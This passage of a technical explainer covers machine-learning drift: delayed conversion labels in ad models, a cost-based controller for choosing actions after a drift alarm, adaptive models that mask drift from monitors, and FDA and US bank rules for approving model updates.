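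Repeating only the successes also changes the mix of inputs, because clicks that often lead to purchases appear more often in the data. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) therefore also repeats the confirmed failures, which restores the original mix, and then corrects the labels by weighting.

Another approach models the delay itself. If F(e) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought within e days, a click without a purchase after e days still has a probability of

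p(1 − F(e)) / (1 − pF(e))

of leading to one. With p = 10% and F(1) = 58.7%, this is 4.4%, so the training data should count the click as 4.4% of a success. The 2014 method assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, which fits the Criteo data badly. An exponential curve with 58.7% of purchases on the first day would reach 98.8% by the fifth, whereas an even spread of the rest over 30 days gives about 64%.

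Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, drop that assumption. They split the rate observed after a short window o into two parts:

rate after o = rate in the long window × share of buyers already seen by o

If 3% of the travel agent's clicks have led to a purchase after one day, and 30% of its eventual buyers buy within that time, the long-run rate is 10%. Few purchases from new clicks could mean either a low purchase rate or long delays, so a separate part of the model learns the delays from purchases as they arrive. It also adjusts for the amount of traffic on earlier days, which prevents the error after a jump in traffic. In a live test on the video company Kuaishou's advertising system, the method raised revenue by 1.9% and purchases by 2.1%, and the company then adopted it for all traffic.

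The method assumes that customers in the same group keep the same pattern of delays. If buyers become slower, the model will underestimate the purchase rate until enough late purchases have come in. Delays can also vary between datasets. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) found maximum delays of 18 and 22 hours for two private customers, compared with 12 days in the Criteo data it used.

A longer waiting window catches more of each day's purchases but leaves fewer days of clicks to use. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, proves that when the period for collecting data is fixed, a moderate window can beat using labels immediately. Suppose an advertiser with 1,000 clicks a day has 30 days to collect data. A one-day window covers 29 days of clicks and finds about 1,700 purchases, while a five-day window covers 25 days and finds about 1,610. With no window, the advertiser finds none.

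### Choosing an action after an alarm

While waiting for labels and approval for a new model, an operator has several less demanding options. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses among seven actions. The next table lists the actions and their assigned costs, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Buy labels | 0.05 per label |
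| Recalibrate the probabilities with the labels that have arrived | 0.2 |
| Hand some cases to people | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model on unlabelled inputs | 1.0 |
| Go back to an earlier, validated model | 1.5 |
| Retrain on the labels that have arrived | 12.0 |

At each step the controller does the following:

1. Compute the MMD between recent and reference inputs, the change in the model's average uncertainty and, from returned labels, the change in calibration.
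2. Use these to update the probabilities of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift, and drift in one subgroup.
3. Check the labels of a random sample of recent cases, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is above the agreed limit, hand cases to people and schedule a return to an earlier model. If the controller has done that too recently, schedule retraining.
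5. If the bound is within the limit, choose the cheap action with the highest expected benefit minus cost.

For step 5, the operator needs a table of how much each action helps in each situation. Suppose adaptation gains 3 units under covariate shift and loses 2 under concept drift, while recalibration gains 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that the operator deducts 1.0 unit for adaptation and 0.2 for recalibration. If covariate shift has a probability of 70% and concept drift 20%, adaptation has a net value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 − 1.0 = 0.7, and recalibration has 0.6. If the probabilities are 50% and 40%, the net values are −0.3 and 0.5. A modest change in the probabilities therefore reverses the choice, and they are often uncertain without new labels.

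The bound in step 3 protects against a wrong diagnosis. For n sampled labels at step t, it is the error rate in the sample plus

√(ln(π²n² / (6δ_t)) / (2n)), with δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

where δ is the acceptable probability that the bound ever fails. The bound requires many labels. With δ = 5%, a limit of 20% and a sample error rate of 10%, the first check needs about 880 labels before the controller can treat the model as safe. At step 200 it needs about 1,460.

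Label delay also limits how current the bound can be. The main description says the bound covers the most recent cases, but the published algorithm samples from a window that ends one label delay ago. In the experiments, this delay is 50 steps, so the bound can't reflect the last 50 steps. A shift therefore starts doing damage before the controller can measure it, unless the operator can pay for faster labels.

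Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue slides from a series of hospitals. They report no violations of the error limit at a total cost of 24.6 units, compared with three violations at 58.0 for constant adaptation and nine at 41.5 for scheduled retraining. These results are hard to accept as reported, because the controller's recovery time was 62 steps. They define recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a shift until the error is back within the limit, so the error must have exceeded the limit for 62 steps, which should count as 62 violations, not zero. The 880 labels for one check would also cost 44 units, more than the reported total, unless many labels were free.

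The design is still a useful checklist because each action suits a different problem. Going back to an earlier model, which a bank has already approved, helps if a recent update caused the problem or if old conditions have returned. It doesn't help with conditions that no model has been trained on.

Handing the model's least certain cases to people takes effect immediately, but how much it helps depends on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. Suppose the error rate has risen to 20% on 300 predictions a day, and the operator hands over the 30 least certain cases. If the model would have been wrong on 40% of those, the error rate on the rest falls only to 17.8%. The reviewers' answers also provide early training labels, but only for unusually hard cases.

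Buying labels is the action that benefits most from an early alarm. After a shift, Castellani and colleagues bought labels at four times the normal rate, then at half the normal rate until the total was back on budget. Accuracy rose considerably at the same total cost. An operator who normally buys 20 labels a day, for example, could buy 80 a day for ten days and then 10 a day for 60 days, for the usual total of 1,400. Castellani and colleagues triggered the extra purchases with a detector that monitors the inputs, because detectors that relied on the bought labels raised the alarm too late. Most of their tests created shifts by corrupting informative features, so the shifts were certain to show up in the inputs.

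The operator also has to decide which cases to label. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the current error rate. For training, Gaikwad recommends labeling cases on which plausible models disagree and whose labels are unlikely to arrive in time otherwise. Part of the labeling budget should therefore go to a random sample, even if the rest goes to the most informative cases.

### When adaptation hides the drift

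Some models update themselves whenever a label arrives. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model can recover so quickly that a separate error monitor never raises an alarm.

They studied an adaptive random forest, whose trees learn from every label and which replaces a tree when an internal detector finds a change. The monitor was a cumulative sum. After each label it updates its score S:

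S_new = max(0, S_old + e − p₀ − 0.01)

Here e is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, p₀ is the normal error rate, and 0.01 is a tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. If the error rate jumps by 33 percentage points, S rises by about 0.32 per label and reaches a threshold of 50 after about 156 labels. If the forest recovers after 60 labels, S peaks at about 19 and then slowly falls.

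In 100 runs with a jump of this size, the monitor detected none of the changes. When the experimenters prevented the forest from replacing trees, the monitor detected 49. Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra errors, so switching off the internal detectors would not have been enough.

With a threshold of 25, larger changes could be harder to detect than smaller ones. The monitor detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change.

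The type of monitor matters too. On simulated financial data with 1,080 changes, a cumulative monitor, which adds up errors, detected none when applied to the adaptive forest and 913 when applied to a forest without the internal detectors. ADWIN, which compares older and newer errors, detected 1,063 with the adaptive forest. On real recordings of insects, the problem was too many alarms. New trees made extra mistakes while they were still learning, and the monitor raised 86 alarms for a single gradual change, compared with seven for a simple decision tree.

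A missed alarm can matter even if the model has already recovered. A bank may want to know that its customers' behaviour has changed, for example because other models use the same data. Giving up adaptation to detect the change can greatly reduce accuracy. After the most severe change, the forest without internal detectors was about 75% accurate, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. An operator can avoid choosing between accuracy and detection by letting the adaptive model make the predictions and monitoring a frozen copy that runs alongside it.

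These experiments assume that each label arrives before the next prediction. Late labels should make this blind spot smaller. With a 10-day delay and 300 predictions a day, the model makes 3,000 predictions after a change before it can learn from any of their labels. The errors then reach the monitor as one long run, and the score in the example passes 50 after about 156 of them. The monitor therefore raises an alarm, though late, if it scores the original predictions. If it instead scores the updated model on the same inputs, the errors may disappear again.

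Adapting on unlabelled inputs brings the problem back, since the model can change before any labels arrive. It can also mask a shift from a detector that uses the model's internal features. Tent, for example, rescales those features to the current batch, which can remove the difference that an MMD test would measure. Taking the detector's features from the frozen copy solves this too.

### Updates that need no fresh approval

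The deployment delay depends partly on regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance. Its current recommendations for devices with AI are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalized in August 2025.

The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission for each one.

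Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2022, according to an article by the professional society RAPS on a related draft for medical devices (*FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*). A plan can cover changes that would otherwise need a new submission, including some that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The final guidance also sets out when a change still needs its own submission and what the manufacturer must do about labelling and quality control (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

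For example, a company might plan to retrain a model every three months on newly diagnosed scans and release each new version only if it finds enough tumours in a fixed set of test images. The company would still need time for its own tests, but it wouldn't have to wait for the FDA before each release. Extending the model to a new disease would probably fall outside the plan.

The test set may also need updating. If the patients have changed but the test images haven't, a model adapted to the new patients could fail the test while an outdated one passes. Such a plan therefore depends on collecting fresh labels, which many manufacturers may not be prepared to do. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

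The current guidance for US banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal agencies issued on April 17, 2026, to replace their 2011 guidance. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

Under the guidance, banks validate their own models, generally before first use, and the agencies don't ask them to get a regulator's approval for each update. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete, as long as it pays closer attention to the model's limitations, informs the people concerned and considers safeguards such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A harmful shift could well create such a need. When a model performs much worse than expected, the agencies suggest that the bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it.

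The guidance isn't enforceable, so US regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. A bank can therefore review a small change, such as a recalibration, more quickly than a large one, such as a new model.

Neither document applies outside the United States. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the 28 days at BGL BNP Paribas to quality assurance and manual validation. The bank may be able to shorten these steps for small changes.

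Corrections that need no new labels could also be approved in advance. A bank could validate a procedure for adjusting its model to new class frequencies, with limits on the size of the adjustment and a rule for switching it off if labels later show that the shift was of another kind. After a shift on day 1, the bank could correct its predictions within days instead of waiting until day 48 for a retrained model.
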